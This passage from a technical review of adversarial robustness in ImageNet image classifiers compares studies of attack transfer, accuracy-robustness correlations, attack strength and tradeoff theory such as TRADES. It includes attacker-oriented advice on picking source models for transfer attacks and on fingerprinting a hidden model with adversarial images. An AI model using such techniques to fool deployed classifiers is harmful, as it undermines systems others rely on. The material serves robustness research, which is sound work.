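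The VGG networks are the exception to the family pattern. Images built on VGG 16 or VGG 19 transferred well to all the other models under every attack, but images built on other models often did not transfer well to the VGGs. For example, images from VGG 16 fooled Inception-v2 easily, while images from Inception-v2 did poorly against the VGGs. Su and colleagues suggest this is because VGG consists of plain convolutions, on which the other networks build. In the 2016 comparison the ResNets had transferred best, but Rozsa and colleagues attributed this to the larger changes needed to fool a ResNet. The 2018 study removed that advantage by giving every source model an equal budget, so its ranking is the better guide for an attacker choosing a source model.

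An attacker can also use the family pattern to identify a hidden model. Su and colleagues propose submitting adversarial images built on several known architectures and recording which ones succeed. If those from a DenseNet work far better than the rest, the hidden model is probably a DenseNet too.

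## Why later studies of normally trained models disagree

Su and colleagues tested models published by 2017, the most accurate of which reached 82.7%. Later researchers have compared many more models, including transformers and networks trained on much larger datasets. Some of their results contradict the 2018 conclusion that more accurate models are easier to fool, and some contradict each other. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies differ in how they measure robustness and how they select models.

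### The correlation across 326 models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, collected 326 publicly available ImageNet models and scored each on nine properties, including clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and parameter count. To measure adversarial robustness, they attacked every model with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twice the usual ImageNet budget. They divided the accuracy that remained under each attack by the clean accuracy $a$ and took the geometric mean of the two ratios:

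$$\text{relative robustness} = \sqrt{\frac{a_{\text{FGSM}}}{a}\cdot\frac{a_{\text{PGD}}}{a}} .$$

Suppose a model labels 80% of the unmodified images correctly, 40% under FGSM and 5% under PGD. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.0625, and the relative robustness is 0.18.

Hesse and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of properties. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both properties, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. For clean accuracy and relative robustness it was 0.44, so the more accurate models tended to be harder to fool, contrary to Su and colleagues' conclusion. Parameter count had a weaker correlation with relative robustness, at 0.18.

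The correlation across the 326 models is positive because many old or very small networks have low accuracy and low robustness, while many recent ones do better on both. SqueezeNet, a tiny network from 2016, has 58% accuracy and a relative robustness of 0.01, and VGG 16 has 72% and 0.02. ConvNeXtV2-B, a successor to ConvNeXt, has 87% and 0.28. The set also includes some adversarially trained models, but these did not produce the positive correlation. The 11 that Hesse and colleagues matched with normally trained counterparts average 74% clean accuracy and 0.52 relative robustness, and models with low accuracy and high robustness lower the correlation.

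These old and new networks differ in training as well as in architecture. If training recipes improved over the years in a way that raised both accuracy and robustness, the correlation would be positive even if architecture had no effect on robustness.

### Longer training recipes and stronger attacks

Hesse and colleagues also compared standard versions of 19 architectures with versions of the same architectures trained using three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). The recipes combine data augmentation, a multi-label loss and newer optimisers, and none of them uses adversarial examples. A1 runs for 600 epochs (passes through the training images), A2 for 300 and A3 for 100. Average relative robustness was 0.12 for the standard versions, 0.32 for A3, 0.41 for A2 and 0.47 for A1, while average clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%.

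On this measure, changing only the training recipe made the same architectures almost four times as robust. ResNet-50's relative robustness rose from 0.03 to 0.55 with the A1 recipe, higher than the 0.36 that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached in the same study. Hesse and colleagues believe that the better training moves the decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, further from the images.

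When a normally trained network outscores an adversarially trained one, there is reason to suspect that the attack was too weak. A score of 0.55 means that PGD left at least 30% of the correctly classified images intact, because 0.55² is 0.30 and the FGSM ratio can hardly be more than 1. Su and colleagues fooled all 18 of their models with high success rates using ten iterations of I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, and their attack had to produce randomly chosen target classes. The PGD attack behind the 0.55 score had an easier task, since any wrong label counted and its budget was large.

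Hesse and colleagues repeated their comparisons with AutoAttack. They do not state the budget, but it was probably 4/255. In these comparisons, two adversarially trained networks from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) score 0.73 and 0.74. Dividing the networks' published robust accuracies at 4/255 by their clean accuracies gives almost the same values, 0.74 and 0.75. The table shows how each change in training affected the averages of the matched models.

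| Change in training | Architectures or pairs | Clean accuracy | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A1, 600 epochs | 19 | 79% → 80% | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Recipe A3, 100 epochs | 19 | 79% → 78% | 0.12 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Self-supervised pre-training, then full fine-tuning | 25 | 81% → 84% | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Semi-supervised training | 13 | 80% → 82% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
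| ImageNet-21k, convolutional networks | 14 | 82% → 84% | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.03 → 0.04 |
| ImageNet-21k, transformers | 16 | 81% → 84% | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.09 → 0.05 |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 82% → 74% | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |

In self-supervised pre-training, the network first learns from unlabelled images. Semi-supervised training uses both labelled and unlabelled images. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 14 million images in 21,000 classes.

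Most of the gain from the long recipes disappears under AutoAttack. The increase of 0.35 for A1 shrinks to 0.02, and all three recipes end up at 0.05 regardless of training length. The gains from self-supervised and semi-supervised training also vanish. Only adversarial training keeps its advantage. The most likely explanation is partial gradient masking, and the training loss may contribute to it. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of cross-entropy, but the A recipes train with a different loss. AutoAttack adds a second loss and an attack that needs no gradients. Hesse and colleagues did not test this explanation.

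The long recipes may still have a small real benefit. The rise from 0.03 to 0.05 is statistically significant, and a budget of four levels is too large to detect small improvements. If a recipe doubled the typical distortion needed to fool a model from half a level to one level, nearly every image would still fail at four.

Another result in the same study makes the size of the gain doubtful. On ImageNet-C, a set of test images with added noise, blur and similar damage, accuracy relative to clean accuracy fell from 0.50 for the standard models to 0.06 for those trained with A1. Some models trained without the A recipes have equally low scores. RegNet-y-4gf, from a family of convolutional networks, scores 0.02, whereas a smaller member of the family scores 0.52 and a larger one 0.60. Its relative adversarial robustness is also unusually high, at 0.17 compared with 0.03 and 0.05. Architecture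 can hardly explain such large differences between neighbouring sizes, so the RegNet-y-4gf weights were either trained or tested differently from the others.

AutoAttack reduced the robustness of almost all normally trained models to below 0.1. Across the whole collection, mean robustness dropped from 0.20 to 0.04, and the rank correlation between the two robustness measures was 0.64, so many models changed rank. Hesse and colleagues report that every statistically significant correlation still supported the same conclusion, including the positive one between accuracy and robustness. They argue for keeping FGSM and PGD in their benchmark because AutoAttack leaves too little difference between normally trained models. But the recipe comparison suggests that some of the differences under these weaker attacks don't reflect robustness. Using AutoAttack with a much smaller perturbation budget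 would separate the models without this problem.

### The scale of the training data

Newer models are often trained on far more images than the 1.28 million in ImageNet-1k. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the extra data makes them more robust by comparing 36 models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The models include supervised networks such as ResNet-50 and Swin, self-supervised ones such as DINOv2, and contrastive ones such as CLIP, which learn to match images with their captions.

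Their attacks differ greatly from PGD and AutoAttack. The attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients, and the size of the change has no limit. Zimmerli and colleagues used six categories of altered images:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent geometric masks laid over the picture
- a second, more adjustable set of such masks
- manipulations with objects from COCO, another image collection
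- the damaged images of ImageNet-C
- the drawings, cartoons and other artistic versions of objects in ImageNet-R

For each category they measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the change. Where they lacked the original images, they estimated ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on the altered images to accuracy on a similar set of clean images. For attacks where they had both versions, this estimate was too low by 3.1 percentage points on average, because models classify some images correctly only after the change.

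The average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. These two figures overlap, because the larger models usually had more training data (the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59). Zimmerli and colleagues therefore also fitted both together:

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

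in percent. The effect of parameters hardly changes in this fit, but most of the effect of data disappears. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted success rate by 13.5 points in the separate fit and by only 2 points in the joint one.

Individual models are often much further than 2 points from the prediction. The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50, whose actual rate approaches 50%. For DINOv2-G, the largest DINOv2 model, it gives 20%, but the actual rate is 10.3%, the lowest of all 36 models. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, came close to its result but did not beat it, and most of the CLIP models did worse than their amount of training data would suggest. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than quantity.

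The evidence for data quality is suggestive at best. DINOv2 and CLIP also differ in their training objectives, and Zimmerli and colleagues tested the CLIP models without training them on ImageNet's labels. A large Swin network, SwinV2-L, did even better relative to the formula than DINOv2-G, with an actual rate of 16.8% against a predicted 30%, although it had only 14 million training images. Data curation therefore can't be the only thing missing from the formula. Comparisons between CLIP models of the same architecture support data volume instead, since the models were almost always more robust when they had more training data.

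None of this is much evidence about small, deliberately chosen perturbations. In the collection of 326 models, relative adversarial robustness had a rank correlation of 0.01 with accuracy on ImageNet-C and −0.08 with accuracy on drawings, sketches and similar images, neither statistically significant. Two of the six attack categories come from the same kind of tests. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work. They also found that robustness to one visible change need not extend to a similar one. When they fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images with geometric masks, it became robust to new mask shapes but not to new mask colours.

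The two ImageNet-21k rows of the table above are the better evidence on how the amount of training data affects robustness to small perturbations. Training on about ten times as many images raised the AutoAttack score of convolutional networks from 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered that of transformers from 0.09 to 0.05. It improved clean accuracy in both groups but had no consistent effect on adversarial robustness.

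### Robustness curves

Robust accuracy at one budget is a single point on a curve. Liu and colleagues plotted the whole curve for 55 ImageNet models in a benchmark called ARES-Bench. For each of 1,000 validation images, they used a binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack, usually AutoAttack, makes the model give a wrong label. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose smallest budget is larger than ε. An image that the model misclassifies without any attack has a smallest budget of zero, so the curve starts at the clean accuracy.

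The curve connects the measures that the different studies use. Write $r(\varepsilon)$ for robust accuracy at budget ε, so that $r(0)$ is the clean accuracy. The ratio $r(\varepsilon)/r(0)$ is the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack. The mean of any non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of how many cases exceed each value, so the mean distortion over correctly classified images is

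$$\text{mean distortion} = \int_0^{\infty} \frac{r(\varepsilon)}{r(0)}\,d\varepsilon .$$

Su and colleagues estimated an area of this kind, although their fits used attacks that had to reach a random target class. Relative robustness in the 326-model study is approximately the value of the ratio at a single point, 8/255. The usual leaderboard figure is the value of $r$ at 4/255. If two models' curves cross, their ranking can depend on which of these measures a study reports.

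Here is an invented example. Model M has a clean accuracy of 80% and a mean distortion of half a level, where a level is 1/255. Model N has 60% and a mean distortion of one level. Suppose that the distortions follow an exponential distribution, which gives the curves a simple form. With ε in levels,

$$r_M(\varepsilon) = 0.8\,e^{-2\varepsilon}, \qquad r_N(\varepsilon) = 0.6\,e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

The curves cross where $0.8\,e^{-2\varepsilon} = 0.6\,e^{-\varepsilon}$, which gives $e^{\varepsilon} = 4/3$. At that point ε is 0.29 levels, and both models have a robust accuracy of 45%.

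| Budget (levels) | M, robust accuracy | N, robust accuracy | M, ratio to clean | N, ratio to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 48.5% | 46.7% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 29.4% | 36.4% | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10.8% | 22.1% | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |

For the same two models, a study with a budget of a quarter of a level would find the more accurate one more robust, while a study with a budget of half a level would find it less robust.

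Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a disagreement about transformers. Tang and colleagues (2021) found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues (2021) found no advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the studies' different budgets, which would produce it if the models' robustness curves cross. Tang and colleagues also aligned their models' training settings, so a difference in training may have contributed.

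ARES-Bench contains a real example of crossing curves, from two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-152. At 4/255, the first has a robust accuracy of 46.7% and the second, which has extra layers to filter noise out of its internal features, has 41.0%. At 8/255, the second has the higher robust accuracy. The second was trained against larger perturbations than the first, up to 16/255 according to the main text and 8/255 according to the appendix.

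Among the normally trained models, Liu and colleagues found a pattern like that of M and N. Swin-B, XCiT-L and T2T-24, three transformers with clean accuracies of 82% to 83%, tended to lose accuracy quickly as the perturbation budget grew. ViT resisted large perturbations best, although the largest normally trained ViT reached only 75.2% clean accuracy. This agrees with the 2018 conclusion, but the training recipe may again be the cause. The normally trained ViT-B in ARES-Bench reaches 75.8%, while the ViT-B/16 in the 326-model study reaches 81%, so ARES-Bench probably used a weaker recipe.

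### How the choice of measure affects the result

At budgets of 4/255 and above, the accuracy of normally trained models is so close to zero that their ranking means little. In the invented example, under an attack of four levels, M classifies 0.03% of the images correctly and N 1.1%. Out of 1,000 images, M would most likely get none right and N about 11, with a standard error of about three. Liu and colleagues report that the curves of their normally trained models are very close together and that size has little relation to robustness among these models. Size could still have a real effect at smaller distortions that does not show when accuracy is this low.

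The networks in both the 2018 study and the 326-model study show the same compression. Su and colleagues found AlexNet the most robust of their 18 models in 2018. In the 326-model study, its relative robustness under FGSM and PGD at 8/255 is 0.04, compared with 0.02 for VGG 16, 0.03 for VGG 19, 0.06 for DenseNet-121 and 0.08 for GoogLeNet. The order has changed, but all five scores are near the bottom of the scale, and a difference of one or two hundredths could come from the attack's settings.

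AlexNet's score also shows how much the choice of target class matters. Its fitted distortion in the 2018 study was almost ten levels, yet FGSM and PGD, limited to eight, fooled it on nearly every image. The 2018 fit is for random target classes, whereas FGSM and PGD could succeed with any wrong label. For ResNet-50, Weng and colleagues had found that a random target required about three times the ℓ2 distortion of the runner-up class. Distortions for random targets partly measure how far apart a model keeps unrelated classes, which can vary between architectures independently of how close the nearest wrong label is.

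Dividing by clean accuracy can also reverse a comparison. At a quarter of a level, M has the higher robust accuracy, at 48.5%, but N keeps a larger share of the images it originally classified correctly. Among real models, AlexNet seems better than the standard ResNet-50 because its relative robustness is 0.04 rather than 0.03, but multiplying by their clean accuracies of 57% and 76% gives both a robust accuracy of 2.3%. Somebody deploying a classifier cares about the share of all images it gets right, whereas the ratio is more useful for studying how easily correct decisions change.

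Dividing by clean accuracy does not explain why the 2018 study and the 326-model study disagree, however. Su and colleagues left misclassified images out of their averages, so they also measured robustness only on images that a model gets right. Without the division, the positive correlation across the 326 models would probably be stronger, because multiplying relative robustness by clean accuracy favours the more accurate models.

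### Input resolution

More accurate models often take larger images, so an effect of resolution could look like an effect of accuracy. An image of 384 by 384 pixels has 442,368 colour values, 2.9 times as many as one of 224 by 224. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change each value by up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the image size. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker can shift a class score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. If $m$ stays the same, the attacker can shift the score 2.9 times as far with the larger image.

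But $m$ can fall as $n$ rises. If a network sees an enlarged copy of the same picture and divides each original weight among the pixels that replace the original one, the possible shift is unchanged. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same network would become more robust, because the attacker has to spread a perturbation of fixed total length over more pixels. The effect of resolution on robustness therefore depends on how the network uses the extra pixels and on the norm.

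The larger studies do not isolate this effect. Zimmerli and colleagues gave each model its own standard preprocessing, and Hesse and colleagues mention earlier criticism that AutoAttack is sensitive to image resolution. Hesse and colleagues' collection includes two CLIP models with the same ConvNeXt-L design, one made for 320-pixel images, and both have a relative robustness of 0.08. One pair of models with such low scores can't settle the question. The 2018 study's correction of ℓ2 distortion for image size had a larger and more predictable effect.

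### The frontier and the average

Su and colleagues fitted their line to six models on the Pareto frontier, while Hesse and colleagues calculated their correlation from all 326. A frontier describes the upper edge of a collection and always slopes downward. A correlation describes the collection as a whole and can have either sign. Seven models from the 326-model study show how the two can differ:

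| Model | Clean accuracy | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B, a transformer | 88% | 0.21 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87% | 0.28 |
| SwinV2-B | 86% | 0.26 |
| RegNet-y-32gf, recipe A3 | 82% | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81% | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 76% | 0.03 |
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.04 |

The rank correlation among the seven is 0.64, so the more accurate models tend to be more robust. The frontier consists of EVA02-B, ConvNeXtV2-B and the RegNet, and along it robustness rises from 0.21 to 0.52 as accuracy falls from 88% to 82%. Plotting only the frontier therefore shows a trade-off, even though accuracy and robustness mostly improve together across the full set. The RegNet's score comes from FGSM and PGD and would probably collapse under AutoAttack, but any scores in the same order would give the same rank correlation and frontier.

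This difference alone could reconcile the 2018 fits with the later correlation. But Su and colleagues also made the broader claim that better accuracy generally reduces robustness, and the larger collection of models contradicts it, at least with the attacks that Hesse and colleagues used.

### Combining families with different trends

A correlation over a mixed collection also depends on how many models of each kind it contains. Across their whole collection, Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.01 between adversarial robustness and accuracy on ImageNet-C, but this value describes none of the groups they examined separately. The correlation was positive among transformers and negative among convolutional networks. The negative correlation held for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k but not for those trained on ImageNet-21k. When they kept only models similar to those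 in ARES-Bench, the correlation rose to 0.65, in line with what Liu and colleagues had found.

The correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness seems to depend less on the type of architecture. Hesse and colleagues describe the correlations for convolutional networks and for transformers as similar overall to those for the whole collection, and they do not list the one between accuracy and adversarial robustness as an exception. But the models within each group were trained in different ways, and the recipe comparison shows that training can strongly affect a score from FGSM and PGD. The 19 architectures trained with three A recipes account for 57 of the 326 models. A collection with fewer of these models, or with more adversarially trained ones, would give a different coefficient.

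In ARES-Bench, pre-training on ImageNet-21k made ViT models more robust but Swin models less robust, although it raised clean accuracy in both families. ViT-L's clean accuracy rose from 75.2% to 85.8%, making it the most robust of the normally trained models and less than one percentage point below the most accurate. Swin-B's clean accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.1%. A study could therefore find either that accuracy and robustness improve together or that they trade off, depending on whether it included only ViTs or only Swins. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra data helps ViT more because its design builds in fewer assumptions about images. Because their two ViT-L models differ by ten points in clean accuracy, at least part of the gain may also come from replacing a poorly trained network with a well-trained one.

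## Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Comparisons of existing models show how accuracy and robustness vary together, but not whether a future model could be both more accurate and more robust than any model today. Several groups have studied that question by asking what the best possible classifier would be. Their answers differ because they make different assumptions about the images, the labels and the amount of training data.

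### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the two goals conflict in an invented problem with two equally likely classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one reliable feature, $x_1$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1).$$

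With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless because its sign matches the class only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time. The reliable feature matches only 95% of the time, so a classifier built for clean accuracy will rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, can move every weak feature by $-0.06y$. The average then has a mean of $-0.03y$ and points to the wrong class 99.87% of the time. The same budget can't change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always +1 or −1. Tsipras and colleagues call the weak features non-robust because a small perturbation can reverse what they indicate, even though they help predict the label.

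Their theorem covers every possible classifier for this problem. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

For $p=0.95$, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy (δ = 0.01) has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. At 96% clean accuracy the bound is 76%, and it approaches zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

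The proof uses an attacker who always reverses the weak features. Let $A$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose reliable feature is correct, and $B$ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong, both averaged over the two classes. The clean error is $pA+(1-p)B$, which is at most δ.

Now suppose the attacker alters an input of class $y$ whose reliable feature is correct. The reliable feature still indicates $y$, but the weak ones indicate $-y$. Clean inputs of class $-y$ with a wrong reliable feature have exactly the same distribution, and on those the classifier answers $y$ with probability $B$. That answer was an error before, but it is correct for the attacked input, so the classifier gets a share $B$ of these attacked inputs right. By the same argument it gets a share $A$ right when the reliable feature is wrong. Therefore

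$$\text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)A + pB \le \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pA+(1-p)B\big) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

The middle step leaves the term in $B$ unchanged and can only increase the term in $A$, because $p$ is at least one half.

The bound also gives the problem's Pareto frontier when there are enough weak features for their average to be almost always right. A classifier can follow the weak features but, when they contradict the reliable feature, switch to the reliable one with probability $q$. Its clean accuracy is then $1-0.05q$ and its robust accuracy is $0.95q$. With $q=0.2$ these are 99% and 19%, exactly on the bound, and with $q=1$ both are 95%. The frontier is a straight line along which robust accuracy rises 19 points for each point of clean accuracy lost, until both reach 95%.

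This frontier follows from the distribution, so more training data would not move it. Tsipras and colleagues also showed that the training method determines where on the frontier a model ends up. For $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p \le 0.975$, a support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) has more than 99% clean and less than 1% robust accuracy after normal training. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, and both accuracies become $p$. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The adversarially trained classifier did not use pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold, and normal training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced an even more robust classifier.

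Su and colleagues cited a concurrent proof in a simple setting as a technical explanation of their results. But such a theorem explains little about their 18 models, because it limits the best attainable combinations of accuracy and robustness, and normally trained ImageNet models are far from that limit. The adversarially trained models that Hesse and colleagues collected are, on average, more accurate and far more robust than AlexNet. AlexNet could therefore have been better on both measures, so an unavoidable conflict does not explain the difference between it and NASNet.

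### Natural error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the robust error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, and split it into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can push across the decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy has a natural error of 20% and a boundary error of 35%.

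This equation holds for every classifier, and it implies a conflict only if reducing one part of the error increases the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which it does. The inputs are points between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches each time the input increases by ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the points but has no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. The example depends on perturbations that change the correct label, and the usual ImageNet budget is meant to rule these out.

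Their training method, TRADES, replaces the two error counts with losses that a gradient method can reduce:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss, which rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term compares the model's outputs on the clean image and its worst perturbation, so it penalises outputs that change, whether or not they were correct. For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that terms of this form give an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. Standard adversarial training uses a single loss that compares the output on the perturbed image with the correct label. The right-hand term in TRADES needs no label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled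 images.

The weight $1/\lambda$ controls how much the training favours stable outputs over correct ones. As it approaches zero, TRADES becomes normal training, and if it is very large, the model tends towards giving every image the same label. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked each model with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
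|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by a quarter of a point over the whole range. Varying the weight therefore produces a curve of models from a single architecture, and two architectures trained with different values of the weight may differ only in their position on similar curves. The curve shows what this training method achieved with this network and dataset, and a better method could produce models above it.

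### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that classes of real images are much further apart than the classes in these invented problems. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that every such distribution has a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations of size $r$.

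The classifier in the proof measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and assigns the input to the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. A perturbation smaller than $r$ changes each of these distances by less than $r$. The distance to the correct class stays below $r$ and the distances to the others stay above $r$, so the label doesn't change.

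For ImageNet, they used Restricted ImageNet, a subset that merges some of the original classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. It has 257,748 training images and 10,150 test images. After they removed three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels and two very noisy images, the two closest training images from different classes were 0.180 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 46 levels out of 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.224, or 57 levels. Their attack budget for this dataset was 0.005, just over one level. Both this budget and the usual one of four levels are well within the limit of about 23 levels, which is half of 0.180.

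These distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any two photographs differ greatly in at least one pixel. Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels. The average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.485, compared with 0.492 for the real labels. The minimum fell to zero, but only because the dataset contains duplicates. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair with different random labels was 0.125 apart, four times the attack budget of 0.031. By this test, a robust and accurate classifier also exists for the randomly labelled images, even though it would be no better than guessing on new images.

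The same problem affects Yang and colleagues' reply to Tsipras and colleagues, which points out that the invented distribution is not $r$-separated because normal distributions are unbounded and so the classes overlap. This is true of the distribution, but a finite sample from it would pass the test they applied to images. With 10,000 weak features, two examples almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker's budget is 0.06. The sample would look well separated even though the theorem rules out a classifier that is both very accurate and robust.

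Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove anything about the underlying distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on the test sets, because they found no close pairs there. To show that ordinary networks could represent such a classifier, they trained networks with access to the test images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The CIFAR-10 network had 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy. They did not run this experiment on ImageNet.

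The proof shows that the classifier exists, but not how to find it by training on labelled examples alone. Its construction needs the distance to every possible member of a class, including images that nobody has taken. Restricted ImageNet is also easier than ImageNet. Its dog class combines 118 of the original 1,000 classes, so a classifier doesn't have to distinguish between breeds.

### Learning from a finite number of images

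Networks often learn to resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on new ones. When Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy under PGD was 93% on the training images and 44% on the test images. Dropout, a general remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of a network during training, improved both accuracy and robustness on SVHN. Adding it to TRADES at one setting raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout had not reached an unavoidable tradeoff between them.

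Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how training on additional, correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate. Suppose the correct output is the first of three input coordinates, so the true weights of a linear model are (1, 0, 0). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct output 0. Many weight vectors fit it, and the training method picks the shortest one, (0, 0, 0). If we add the example (1, 1, 0), with the correct output 1, the shortest weight vector that fits both examples is (½, ½, 0). The added example moves the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second, which was already correct, away from 0.

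Whether this hurts depends on how large each coordinate typically is in new inputs. If the coordinates average zero and are uncorrelated, with variances $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the expected squared error changes from $\lambda_1$ to $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/4$, so it rises whenever $\lambda_2$ is more than three times $\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 9$, it rises from 1 to 2.5. This happens even though the extra example is correct and the true weights fit all the data perfectly, because the method favors short weight vectors and so spreads the correction in the wrong direction. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm can't occur if the examples cover every direction of the input space or if all directions have equal variance. The conflict in their model thus comes from limited data combined with an unsuitable rule for choosing among the solutions that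 fit.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew, which fits this account. Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few training images, most clearly on MNIST, and reduced it only as they added more. A theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues discuss, could accommodate both results. It finds that the loss from training against a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, while the loss from training against a strong attacker remains even with infinite data. The experiments can't show which case applies to ImageNet, because no finite training set can show what happens with infinite data.

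If shortage of data is the problem, unlabelled images should help. Robust self-training works in two steps:

1. Train a normal model on the labelled images and use it to label a large set of unlabelled ones.
2. Adversarially train a new model on both sets.

In noiseless linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of this method with unlimited unlabelled data never has a higher clean error than the normal model, and that its robust error equals its clean error. With real networks, the method reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8%, and raised robust accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 from 45.8% to 58.5%. Normal training reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% without the extra images and 96.4% with them, so adversarial training was still 4.6 points less accurate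 when both methods used the same data.

### How robust error treats uncertain labels

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, trace part of the conflict to the usual training objective. They treat the correct answer for an image as a set of probabilities, $p(y|x)$, because some images fit more than one label. The usual robust error compares the model's prediction at a perturbed image $x'$ with the correct probabilities at the original image $x$:

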